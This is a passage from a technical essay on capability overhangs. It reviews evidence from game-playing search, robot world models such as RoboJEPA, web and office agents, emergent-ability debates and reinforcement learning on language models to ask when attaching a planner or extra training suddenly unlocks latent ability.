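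These results suggest that attaching search to a finished predictor immediately yields the smaller part of the gain. The larger part requires training a policy on what the planner finds, as in the imagination training that improved Dreamer 4 over imitation. This takes longer, but it may still be quick compared with training the predictor.

One objection is that Hamrick and colleagues tested most agents on their training tasks, where a good policy leaves little for search to correct. A predictor applied to a new task has no such policy. The researchers partly addressed this by testing agents in unfamiliar mazes in a small version of Pac-Man. Search helped slightly with the learned model and somewhat more with an exact simulator, but the agents still scored far below what direct training on those mazes would have achieved.

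Even on familiar tasks, replacing the learned model with an exact simulator and adding more search raised the median score by only about 2 points, so prediction errors were not the main limit. When the planner used the same simulator but tried actions evenly instead of following the policy's suggestions, performance collapsed. The value network had learned mostly from moves the policy tended to make, and it misjudged the others. A planner therefore needs a good predictor, good proposals, and a reliable way to score unfinished plans.

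### Networks that absorb planning

A large enough network may learn to choose the moves that a search would have found. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They had Stockfish 16, a leading search-based chess program, score every legal move in every position from 10 million human games. They then trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict the scores. The network plays by scoring each legal move once, without looking further ahead, and choosing the move with the highest score.

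In fast games on the website Lichess, the chess model built by Ruoss and colleagues reached a rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. The researchers offer several possible reasons for the gap, including that programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more reliably than people do.

They also ran a tournament that included two programs with and without search. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero.

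| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

A search of 400 simulations added 693 rating points to AlphaZero's policy network and 566 to Leela's stronger one. This fits the idea that a planner adds less to a better network, but two programs are too few to establish it, and 400 simulations is a small search. The searchless network's tournament rating was 2,299, about the same as that of Leela's policy network alone.

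The planning in this experiment was done in advance, when Stockfish scored the moves used for training. The scoring took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing time, and Ruoss and colleagues say that a network trained this way is unlikely to do much better than Stockfish. They also needed Stockfish during play, because when several moves looked certain to win, the network sometimes switched between winning plans without completing any of them. In those positions, they let Stockfish choose the move.

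Later networks play well without searching during play. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a newer Leela network that reaches grandmaster level from its policy alone, though its training also relied on tree search. The strongest chess programs still search during play. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, on a scale for computer programs that isn't comparable with Lichess ratings.

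A network can also learn to do the search itself. Schultz and colleagues trained their model to write out a small search tree as text and then give its move, in a single response. Its play improved steadily as they allowed larger trees. A developer who adds an external planner to such a model may gain less than expected because the model already does part of the planning.

How much planning a passive predictor has absorbed depends on who did the planning in its data. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model that learned mainly by predicting text, reached a chess rating of 1,755 against programs on Lichess, presumably because it had read many games by people who thought ahead. Records of expert work in other fields also contain the results of planning, so a predictor trained on them may already suggest good actions. A planner should add the most where good plans are rare in the records but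 easy to recognize once proposed.

### Search for software agents

Measured gains from decision-time search have been much smaller for software agents than for Go programs. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) tests agents in Microsoft Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The agent proposes several actions, a world model predicts an image of the screen after each one, and the agent then chooses one of the actions. Neither the agent nor the world model receives further training. The scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

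| Language model used as the agent | Alone | With predicted screens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.0 | 41.9 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.6 | 44.2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 47.2 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.2 | 40.7 | 1.5 |

These results are for the best way of presenting the predictions. The paper compares seven types of prediction for each of the four agents, and in 11 of the 28 combinations the agent did worse than it had alone. For example, adding a written description to the predicted image lowered Gemini's score to 36.5. The paper suggests that the two kinds of prediction contradicted each other or that their errors accumulated.

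Training on a world model's predictions has produced larger gains, as it did for MuZero. In *WebWorld*, Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) used more than a million recorded browsing sequences to train a model of how web pages respond to actions. They then used this web model to generate 8,000 practice sequences for training language models. An eight-billion-parameter model improved by 10.9 percent on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of websites, and a 14-billion-parameter model improved by 9.2 percent. The web model was also useful for looking ahead at decision time, and it outperformed GPT-5 in that role. The sizes of the two projects' gains aren't directly comparable because the projects used different tasks and models.

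Shallow search is one likely reason for the small gains. The web agent in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) simulates only one step ahead, as an earlier system did. If none of the proposed actions is suitable, it explains what is wrong with them and asks the language model for new ones.

Longer plans can also fail because websites change unexpectedly. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) compares an agent that plans a whole task in advance with one that decides after seeing each page. The agent that planned in advance completed fewer tasks overall, although the paper recommends this approach for sites that behave predictably.

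The Office experiments used language models from 2024 and 2025, so they don't settle how much search would add to the much stronger models of late 2026. Those models propose better actions, which gives a planner more to choose from, but a separate world model may contribute less because they may already predict more of the consequences themselves. The experiments show that attaching a working predictor and a simple planner to an agent doesn't guarantee a large gain in ability.

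### Why returns diminish as plans get longer

Silver and colleagues estimate that a game has about b^d possible move sequences, where b is the number of options per step and d is the number of steps. Chess has about 35 moves per position and 80 moves per game, which gives more than 10^123 sequences. Go has about 250 moves per position and 150 moves per game, which gives more than 10^359. Exhaustive search is infeasible in both games, and faster computers barely help. With a thousand times more computation, an exhaustive planner can look only about four steps further ahead when there are five options per step, and about two moves further ahead in chess.

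AlphaGo reduced the problem by using its policy network to ignore most moves and its value network to judge positions without playing to the end. Further search still brought diminishing returns. On one machine, going from one parallel search process to two added 190 Elo points, and going from 16 to 32 added 89. Across many machines, going from 176 to 280 graphics processors added only 28 Elo points.

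The *WebOperator* (2025) web agent searches far less. Its standard settings allow three options per step and a depth of five, or 243 possible sequences, but the whole search for a task can take at most 20 steps.

The 2 percent example shows how steeply the number of proposals needed can rise with plan length. Suppose the 2 percent applies to a 20-step plan, and a longer task consists of several such stages, each with its own 2 percent chance. The table shows how many proposals a planner with a perfect predictor needs for 87 percent success. In the third column, the planner can check only whether a complete plan works. In the last column, it can also check whether each stage has succeeded, so it can settle one stage before starting the next.

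| Steps in the task | Chance that one plan works | Proposals, judging only complete plans | Proposals, judging every 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 0.04% | about 5,000 | about 270 |
| 60 | 0.0008% | about 250,000 | about 460 |

Each additional stage multiplies the number of proposals a planner needs by 50, unless it has a way to judge partial progress, in which case the number grows only slightly faster than the length of the task. AlphaGo's value network provided such judgments, and people provided them for the robot arm and Dreamer 4. Without reliable judgments of partial progress, a planner may add little on long tasks, even with a good predictor.

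## Why planning fails until prediction errors are small enough

The planner in the 2 percent example had a perfect predictor, but real predictors make mistakes, and a long plan has many steps at which a mistake can make it fail. Suppose a kitchen robot follows a 50-step plan, and each step turns out as predicted with probability p, independently of the others. The whole plan then works with probability p^50.

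| Reliability per step | Chance that all 50 steps work | Plan length with an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 61% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | about 690 steps |

Raising this predictor's accuracy from 95 to 99 percent per step makes the robot almost eight times as likely to finish, though the improvement would look modest in a test of single steps. The robot has an even chance of finishing a plan whose length in steps is about 0.7 divided by the error rate per step, so a tenfold cut in errors allows plans ten times as long.

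Success rates on real tasks can be higher or lower than this arithmetic implies. A robot that replans after each action can recover from some errors, such as a slipped cup, but within a rollout one error can cause the next. Dreamer 4's success rate drops from 90 percent for stone pickaxes to 0.7 percent for diamonds, which is consistent with compounding errors, although the later stages are also harder in themselves.

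### How much a wrong model can cost

The simulation lemma limits how far an imperfect model can mislead. It comes from *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002). Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it this way for rewards between 0 and 1:

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

- V(s) is the total discounted reward that a policy earns on average in the real environment, starting from state s. V̂(s) is the total that the same policy earns inside the model.
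- γ is the discount, between 0 and 1. The effective horizon, H = 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter. A discount of 0.98 gives a horizon of 50.
- ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward for one step.
- ε_T is the largest one-step prediction error. It adds up the differences between the predicted and true probabilities of every possible next state. If the model puts 1 percent of the probability on the wrong state, ε_T is 0.02, because one state gets too much and another too little.

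The second term equals γH²ε_T/2, so it grows with the square of the horizon. A wrong prediction can occur at any of about H steps and spoil the rewards of every later step. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) gives a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the limit is the one-step error times H(H − 1)/2. That multiplier is 1,225 for 50 steps and 4,950 for 100.

The lemma bounds the error in the model's estimate of one fixed policy's value. A planner picks the policy that looks best in the model, and Lobel and Parr show that the resulting loss can be up to twice that bound, because the model may underestimate the value of the best policy and also overestimate the value of the one the planner picks.

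They also show that the original limit exaggerates at long horizons. It lets the model misplace fresh probability at every step, until more than 100 percent has gone astray. Their replacement is exact for the worst case. When the model predicts rewards perfectly, it simplifies to a share of the highest possible total reward:

largest error = x/(1 + x), where x = γHε_T/2

The number of steps a model can get wrong within the planning horizon is roughly its one-step error multiplied by the horizon. If the model misplaces 1 percent of the probability at each step, the largest possible error is 8 percent of the total at a horizon of 10 steps, 33 percent at 50 and 91 percent at 1,000. So a model is sure to be good enough for planning only if its one-step error is well below one divided by the horizon.

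Many models do better than the worst case, partly because some situations forgive errors. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) analyzes systems without randomness, where the gap between the predicted and the real state after t steps is at most

gap ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(t−1))

The one-step error is ε, and L is the largest factor by which a small difference between two states can be multiplied in one step, including the effect of the policy's reaction to it. L is below 1 for a marble rolling in a bowl, so old errors fade, and above 1 for a broom balanced on a fingertip, so they grow. With an error of 1 millimeter per step, the prediction after 50 steps can be off by about 1 centimeter if L is 0.9, 5 centimeters if L is 1, and more than a meter if L is 1.1.

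The location of the errors also matters. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that averages the error over the states and actions the policy reaches inside the model. The version in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds a term for how far the policy departs from the behavior that produced the training data. A low error on recorded data therefore guarantees little about plans that don't appear in that data, and a planner is useful largely because it finds such plans.

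### Planners find the model's mistakes

Suppose that 2 in every 100 plans are good. A predictor labels both as good, but it also gives that label to 5 percent of the 98 bad plans, or about five. Only two of these roughly seven plans are good, so a plan labeled good works about 29 percent of the time, even though the predictor labels 95 percent of all plans correctly.

Proposing more plans doesn't help. With a perfect predictor, 100 proposals gave 87 percent success. With this one, a planner that picks at random among the approved plans can't get beyond 29 percent, however many it considers. In general, if g is the share of plans that are good and f is the share of bad plans that the predictor wrongly approves,

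P(good | approved) = g/(g + f(1 − g))

The table applies this formula to the 20-step task, where 2 percent of plans work, and to the 40-step task, where 0.04 percent do.

| Bad plans wrongly approved | Approved plan works, 20 steps | Approved plan works, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 67% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 29% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 80% |

The planner's success rate rises fastest as the rate of false approvals drops below the share of plans that are good. On the 40-step task, cutting false approvals from 5 percent to 1 percent leaves the planner nearly useless, but cutting them to 0.01 percent raises its success rate to 80 percent.

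A planner that searches for the highest-scoring plan can do worse than one that picks plans at random. If the world model wrongly predicts that a gripper can pass through the side of a cup, plans that rely on this error will score well, and the cross-entropy method will concentrate its search on them. Researchers call this model exploitation. Wang and colleagues list physically impossible contact among the common faults of current world models, along with objects that appear or vanish without cause and identical actions that have different results at different times. A planner can exploit any of these faults.

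One remedy is to keep the planner close to recorded behavior, as a penalty did in Dreamer 4's training. Predictions are more reliable for behavior the data cover, but the planner then has less room to improve on what people already do.

### Accurate predictions that don't support planning

Training a predictor usually means reducing its average error over the whole scene, but a planner needs accurate predictions of the few things its actions change. Researchers call this difference objective mismatch. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of it.

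A small world model succeeded in 98 percent of trials at PushT, a simulated task of pushing a large T-shaped block into place. The same kind of model, trained on scenes with several small objects, succeeded in only 3 of 1,200 trials. The tasks were feasible, since a scripted controller that could read the simulator's state solved every trial at three of the four difficulty levels.

The pusher in these scenes rarely hit anything. Under random actions, 0.37 percent of the image changed at each step, compared with 0.64 percent in PushT, and the objects moved 24 to 50 times less than PushT's T-shaped block. A model could therefore keep its prediction error low while ignoring actions. Strohm and colleagues couldn't recover the position of the pusher or the objects from the model's internal summaries of the image. The model's rollouts were no more accurate than a copy of the present scene. Since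 every action led to nearly the same predicted future, the planner had no basis for choosing one action over another.

The fix was a small extra network trained to infer from two successive summaries which action came between them. This forced the model to keep the information that actions affect. The extra network added less than 1 percent to the model's parameters, and the researchers discarded it after training. Overall success rose from 0.3 to 35 percent. The agent solved 99 percent of trials that only required moving the pusher and 16 percent of the hard pushing trials, but none of the hardest. The gain disappeared when the action labels were shuffled.

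Applying the extra training only to the encoder, which makes the summaries, raised success to 29 percent, while applying it only to the part that predicts the next summary raised success to just 1 percent. This matters for an overhang because a developer who attached a planner to the finished model would have found almost no ability, and a better search procedure would not have supplied the information missing from the summaries. Passive training doesn't always cause this fault, since V-JEPA 2's encoder learned without any actions and still supported planning for a robot arm. But developers can't tell from the prediction error alone whether their model has the fault.

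### RoboJEPA: one planner, eight sizes of predictor

The most direct evidence on how planning improves with prediction comes from *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), a Meta project that built on V-JEPA 2. The project trained action-conditioned world models of eight sizes, from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, on recordings from 12 types of robot. All eight used the same frozen encoder and the same planner, the cross-entropy method with identical settings, so differences in success came from the predictors. The planner received one image of the finished task, without the intermediate goal images that people had supplied to V-JEPA 2's robot arms.

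#### A smooth law for prediction error

The researchers measured how far each model's predictions were from the real outcome over nine-step rollouts in unfamiliar scenes. The lowest error at each level of training compute followed a smooth curve:

L(C) = E + A × C^(a − b ln C)

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. A, a and b are constants that set the shape of the curve. The researchers fitted the curve to the models with up to 2 billion parameters and used it to predict the errors of the two larger models. The predictions were off by 0.0006 on average for real robot scenes and 0.0014 for simulated ones, where total errors were around 0.2. The largest models' errors were already close to E, so further progress probably depends more on new data than on larger models.

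#### Abilities that appear at different points

Success at tasks in a simulated kitchen didn't follow one such curve.

| Task | Planner looks ahead | Compute at which the ability appears | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 1 step | about 10^20 operations | graded |
| Carry a held object | 1 step | about 3 × 10^20 | graded |
| Reach around an obstacle | 5 steps | about 10^21 | graded |
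| Push an object | 5 steps | about 10^22 | pass or fail |

Tasks that need a longer look-ahead came later, as expected from the simulation lemma. But the horizon can't be the whole explanation, because pushing an object took ten times as much compute as avoiding an obstacle, even though both needed the same look-ahead. For pushing, the planner also needs predictions of what happens on contact. In the pushing task, the robot started and ended in the same position, so only the object's position visibly differed between the start and the goal.

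The obstacle result depended on how Zholus and colleagues trained the models. They first used rollouts of only two steps. Prediction error fell smoothly with compute, but larger models were often no better at getting around the obstacle, and the 300-million-parameter model did better than the one with a billion. They then repeated only the final phase of training, with ten-step rollouts and some sharper images. After that, success rose steadily with compute. Models below 300 million parameters still scored about 0.3 out of 1, the score for an arm stuck on the wrong side of the obstacle. Larger models began to get past it at about 10^21 operations, and the improvement leveled off near 10^22.

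Based on the paper's figures for compute per step, that final phase used roughly 5 percent of the largest model's training compute. This is more than the 1 percent in the example definition of "within reach", but still little compute for an ability that the same models had lacked. The researchers changed the rollout length and the image sharpness together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

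#### Real robots, and policies that imitate

The team also tested the models on a real robot arm, with 30 attempts per task. For comparison, they ran two policies, π0-FAST and π0.5, that learned by imitating recorded robot behavior. The table shows success rates for some of the models.

| System | Grasp | Lift and hold | Pick up and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 22 million parameters | 30% | 2% | 17% |
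| RoboJEPA, 300 million | 37% | 18% | 17% |
| RoboJEPA, 2 billion | 43% | 40% | 31% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The largest planner-based agent was far ahead at grasping and lifting, while both imitators beat every RoboJEPA model at picking up and placing. Zholus and colleagues suggest that this is because the imitators' training data contained many examples of moving objects from one place to another but few instructions to lift. A planner that works from a goal image doesn't depend on such instructions. However, the imitators received written instructions instead of images and had extra training on data from this type of robot, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of planning.

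These results show no sharp threshold. The smallest model grasped objects in 30 percent of attempts, and success at lifting rose across the whole range of model sizes. Placing improved little, and with 30 attempts the difference between 17 and 27 percent could be chance. However, only models with at least 2 billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often opened it and dropped the object.

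### Several abilities at once

If nobody had attached a planner to these models until training compute had passed 10^22 operations, the first agent would have been able to reach, carry, avoid obstacles and push objects, all in the same week. A team that had tested a planner from the start would have seen those abilities appear over a hundredfold increase in compute, which takes four years if compute grows tenfold every two years.

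The delay would cause the jump, because a planner attached late would deliver all the accumulated improvement at once, even if there were no thresholds and every ability improved gradually. The thresholds matter because they make early attempts look hopeless. A team that tried pushing at 10^21 operations would have recorded no successes and might have concluded that planning with learned models doesn't work. If such results discourage people from trying again, the longer delay makes the eventual jump larger.

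A planner attached late might also fail at first. Developers who aren't planning with a predictor have no reason to train it on long rollouts or check that it responds to actions. The first test could then go as badly as it did for the two-step RoboJEPA models on obstacles, and performance might jump only after a short repair. So one failed attempt is weak evidence that a predictor has no overhang.

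The thresholds also depend on both the predictor and the planner. RoboJEPA's planner had no learned policy to suggest good candidate actions, and Hamrick and colleagues found such suggestions essential in their tests. With better suggestions, a planner might have succeeded at pushing using a predictor trained with fewer than 10^22 operations. If so, some of the smaller models already had an overhang that this planner couldn't reveal.

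### Are the thresholds an effect of scoring?

The main objection to this account comes from a dispute about language models. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are absent in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that these abilities may only seem sudden because of how they are scored. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their argument, pass-or-fail scores such as exact match show sharp jumps, while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly and predictably.

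*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest case. Let an underlying score z rise slowly with the scale s of the model, and let the model pass when z exceeds a mark τ:

z = a log s + b, and the result is 1 if z > τ and 0 otherwise

The recorded result jumps from 0 to 1 although z did not change suddenly. Similarly, when the 50-step robot plan's reliability per step rose from 95 to 99.9 percent, its chance of completing every step rose from 8 to 95 percent.

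However, the tasks people give agents often have a pass mark built in. A robot that drops the cup at step 40 hasn't delivered it, and its 39 correct steps help nobody. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that a jump is unpredictable than against the claim that it has large effects. If a smooth quantity underlies the jump, observers could track it, which is the reason to use prediction error as a warning sign.

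Some performance thresholds remain even when researchers change the scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 language models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and compared their results on 12 sets of questions with their pretraining loss, which is a model's average error in predicting text. On eight sets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, models of every size did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually.

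Du and colleagues rescored the two sets of exam questions using the probability the model gave to the correct answer, a measure with no pass mark. The threshold stayed in the same place. This answers the objection for those two sets, but the team didn't rescore the mathematical problems. Past the threshold, performance rose gradually rather than suddenly.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also finds that performance on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols, still jumps under a different metric. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that were trained to add numbers and differ only in their random starting point. Even on a continuous score, the models fall into separate groups, only some of which have learned to handle longer sums. The average can therefore rise gradually because a growing share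 of training runs succeed, even though each run changes sharply.

In RoboJEPA's simulated kitchen, the robot earned partial credit for the share of the distance it covered, so pass-or-fail scoring can't explain the first three thresholds. In the obstacle task, the barrier was physical, and no choice of scoring would remove it. The arm could earn about 0.3 by moving toward the goal, but to get further it had to find a way around the obstacle, and completing only half the detour would leave it stuck.

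The evidence for a pushing threshold is weaker because each trial was scored only as a success or a failure. A trial succeeded if the object moved toward its target at all. That standard is lenient, but it could still hide progress, such as a gripper that came closer to the object with each larger model. The scoring may therefore account for part of why pushing appeared later and more suddenly than the other abilities. Even the obstacle result took a tenfold increase in compute to go from first improvement to leveling off, so frequent testing would have shown a steep slope rather than a step.

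### When agents lose track of the present

A planner needs to know the present state before it can predict the next one. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) tested how well language models track that state. In their three kinds of simulated task, an agent moved objects between rooms, found its way through locked doors, or combined software tools in the right order. The agent kept a written record of the state, updated it after every action, and used it to choose the next action. The simulator held the true state, so the researchers could check the record against it at each step.

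In the object-moving task, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time when it had to track 5 rooms, containers and items. With 10, its success depended on how many conditions each action had to meet, and with 20 or more it always failed. In a finer-grained test, its success rate collapsed at about 14.

In failed runs, the agent often chose actions that were sensible given its record of the state, but the record was no longer accurate. In 71 to 78 percent of the failed runs compared, the record stopped matching the true state before the first invalid action, typically two steps before. In nearly all the rest, both happened at the same step. For Haiku in the object-moving task, the record was 84 percent correct three steps before the first invalid action, 68 percent two steps before, 51 percent one step before and 39 percent at the action itself.

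The same dispute about scoring applies here, because success was pass or fail while the accuracy of the record declined over several steps. Part of the sharpness may therefore come from the pass mark. The study also used toy tasks and models well behind those of late 2026. Song and Cai conclude that stronger models collapse later, but their estimates don't follow the models' strength closely. The critical size was 18.9 for GPT-4o-mini, 15.6 for the larger GPT-4o, and 9.8 for Llama-3 70B.

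If the pattern holds more widely, a modest improvement in tracking could let an agent complete a whole class of tasks it now fails. Raising the critical size from 14 to 20 could turn near-certain failure into regular success on tasks with 16 or 18 items. It would change little on tasks with 5 items, where the agent already succeeds, or with 40, where it would still fail. In these puzzles, a developer could get the same gain without improving the model, by having the scaffold compute the exact state after each action. An ordinary program can do this for objects in simulated rooms, but not for a research project or a negotiation, where the agent has to infer the state from incomplete evidence.

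## Language models: prediction came first, agency later

OpenAI released GPT-3, a large text predictor, in 2020. The first agents that could often complete software tasks that take an expert an hour appeared in 2025. The years between are the closest thing to a real test of the overhang idea, because text predictors improved quickly while the agents built on them could do very little.

### What "The Agency Overhang" predicted

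*The Agency Overhang*, a post from spring 2023, appeared within weeks of the release of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. It argued that GPT-4 already did better than people at many short mental tasks but couldn't run a software company or a research program on cancer treatments. According to the post, developers would eventually close this gap, perhaps within weeks or months, and people might underestimate the danger because the models seemed harmless while they couldn't carry out a plan.

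The post described two routes to agency. The first was scaffolding, in which programs such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI had GPT-4 write prompts for itself, keep notes and judge whether its last action had worked. These scaffolds could run on any model, so anyone could switch to a stronger one as soon as it came out. Improving them also took little computing power, and the post warned that models good at programming might eventually improve their own scaffolds. The second route was training models for agency. According to the post, nobody seemed to have fine-tuned a language model to work inside a scaffold, but doing so could help a great deal.

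The post proposed pausing large training runs, studying existing models, and experimenting first with agents built on weaker models such as GPT-3. It rejected building agents early to keep the overhang from growing, because an agent as capable as GPT-4 would already be dangerous. In terms of the overhang formula, it proposed to stop improving the predictor W rather than raise the score of current agents. Developers instead kept training larger models and immediately tried to turn them into agents.

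### Why early scaffolds added little

*GAIA* (2023) tested AutoGPT later that year on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. People answered about 92 percent of the questions correctly. GPT-4 alone answered about 9 percent of the easiest questions and 3 percent of the intermediate ones. Inside AutoGPT, it answered about 14 percent and less than 1 percent. When people chose GPT-4's tools for each question, it answered about 30 and 10 percent. So the tools were useful, but GPT-4 was bad at managing its own work with them.

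METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later measured how much work GPT-4 could do inside a scaffold. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model is expected to complete half the time. (This measures difficulty, unlike a planner's horizon, which counts steps.) The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) updated these estimates and put the original GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes.

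If GPT-4 completed a 3.5-minute stage half the time, and nothing corrected its mistakes, it would complete eight stages in a row, about half an hour's work, only 0.4 percent of the time. A scaffold can correct mistakes only if something notices them, and AutoGPT relied on GPT-4 for that too. GPT-4 also hadn't learned from practice how to continue after its own errors. One early user, who commented on the post after testing AutoGPT, was already worried, expecting that a model able to take in more text, plus small refinements, would keep AutoGPT out of loops and make it very good at planning.

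When METR ran several models on the same tasks in two agent scaffolds, changing the model made far more difference than changing the scaffold. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had a time horizon of 6 minutes in one scaffold and 5 in the other, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had time horizons of 116 and 119 minutes. Both scaffolds were competent, so the comparison doesn't show how the models would have done without one.

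On narrower tasks, additions that took little computation did improve finished models. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues examined better prompts, tools, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on specially produced data. Like Jones in the Hex experiments, they expressed each gain as the increase in training computation that would have improved the score by the same amount.

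Most of the additions were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some to more than a 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1 percent of the computation used in the original training. If training computation grows tenfold every two years, a fivefold gain equals 1.4 years of growth and a 20-fold gain equals 2.6 years. So additions that take little computation could bring out considerable unused ability. But each figure applies only to the tasks used to test that addition, and the gains don't necessarily multiply when developers combine them. A method that improves answers to school mathematics problems may not help an agent that has lost track of its task.

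### Training a predictor to reason

The larger gains came from training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes a model called R1-Zero. The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a text predictor released a few weeks earlier, and applied reinforcement learning without showing it any worked solutions. For each problem, the method works as follows:

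1. The model writes a group of answers, for example 16, with its reasoning.
2. A program gives each answer a reward r of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The method compares each reward with the rest of the group: A = (r − group average)/(group standard deviation).
4. It makes the text of answers with a positive A more likely, and that of answers with a negative A less likely.

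If four of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets an A of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

The model's single-attempt success rate on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. During training, it began writing longer answers in which it checked its steps and went back to try other approaches. It had learned to do some planning in text before answering, as the chess model with the written search tree did. Its knowledge of mathematics still came from its earlier training on text.

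By DeepSeek's figures, this stage took about 101,000 GPU hours, compared with about 2.8 million for the base model. If 4 percent of the original computing time counts as small, V3-Base had an overhang of at least 55 percentage points on this contest. This is the clearest case of the pattern in language models, because the predictor was the same before and after. However, a mathematics contest doesn't require an agent to act, observe the result and continue for hours.

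### Did the training reveal ability or create it?

The gain from training is an overhang only if the base model already had the ability and the training made it usable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes two camps of researchers who disagree about whether training does this or creates new abilities.

#### The evidence from many samples

Researchers try to tell whether training gave a model a new ability or made it use an existing one more reliably by measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Pass@k rises with k, just as the success rate of a planner with a perfect predictor rises with the number of proposals. Suppose training raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 2 to 50 percent on some problem. One attempt now succeeds 25 times as often, but the base model would already have solved the problem more than 99 percent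 of the time if given 256 attempts. If the base model's chance of success on each attempt had been zero, more attempts would not have helped.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues used several mathematics benchmarks to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. This could happen if, for example, the base model could solve 90 of 100 problems, each with a 5 percent chance per attempt, while the trained model could solve only 70, each with an 80 percent chance.

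| Attempts per problem | Base model solves | Trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 56 |
| 10 | 36 | 70 |
| 30 | 71 | 70 |
| 256 | 90 | 70 |

In this example, training made the model far more useful on a single attempt, but it no longer solved 20 problems that it had solved before. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found such losses in one family of models on two mathematics benchmarks. The losses were on problems the base model solves only occasionally, where search over many attempts is most useful.

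In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du found further evidence that reinforcement learning reveals abilities the base model already has. Without further training, they drew each answer x from the base model with probability proportional to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the probability the model gives to the whole answer. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This came close to the results of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and did better on some programming problems. It used several times as much computation per answer, but no checker and no new data. At least on those tasks, much of the gain from reinforcement learning was already available in the base model's probabilities.

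The learning rule explains why training might not go beyond the base model. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, each reward equals the group average, so A is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems requiring new methods are therefore the ones that provide no signal. It argues that a curriculum, which orders the training problems so the model can work up to harder ones, can avoid this problem.

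#### The replies

One objection to the finding that base models overtake trained ones is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as correct. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have about a 23 percent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct. On that measure, reinforcement learning helped at every number of attempts. This weakens the finding, but base models still produce correct solutions.

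*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, including some from a benchmark that wasn't used in training. It also lost the ability to solve others, because training continued on problems it had already mastered. The total number of problems it can solve can therefore fall even while it gains abilities. When the researchers updated the model only on problems it had failed in all of its initial attempts, it solved more problems on difficult benchmarks than the base model did, even when both had 256 attempts at each problem.

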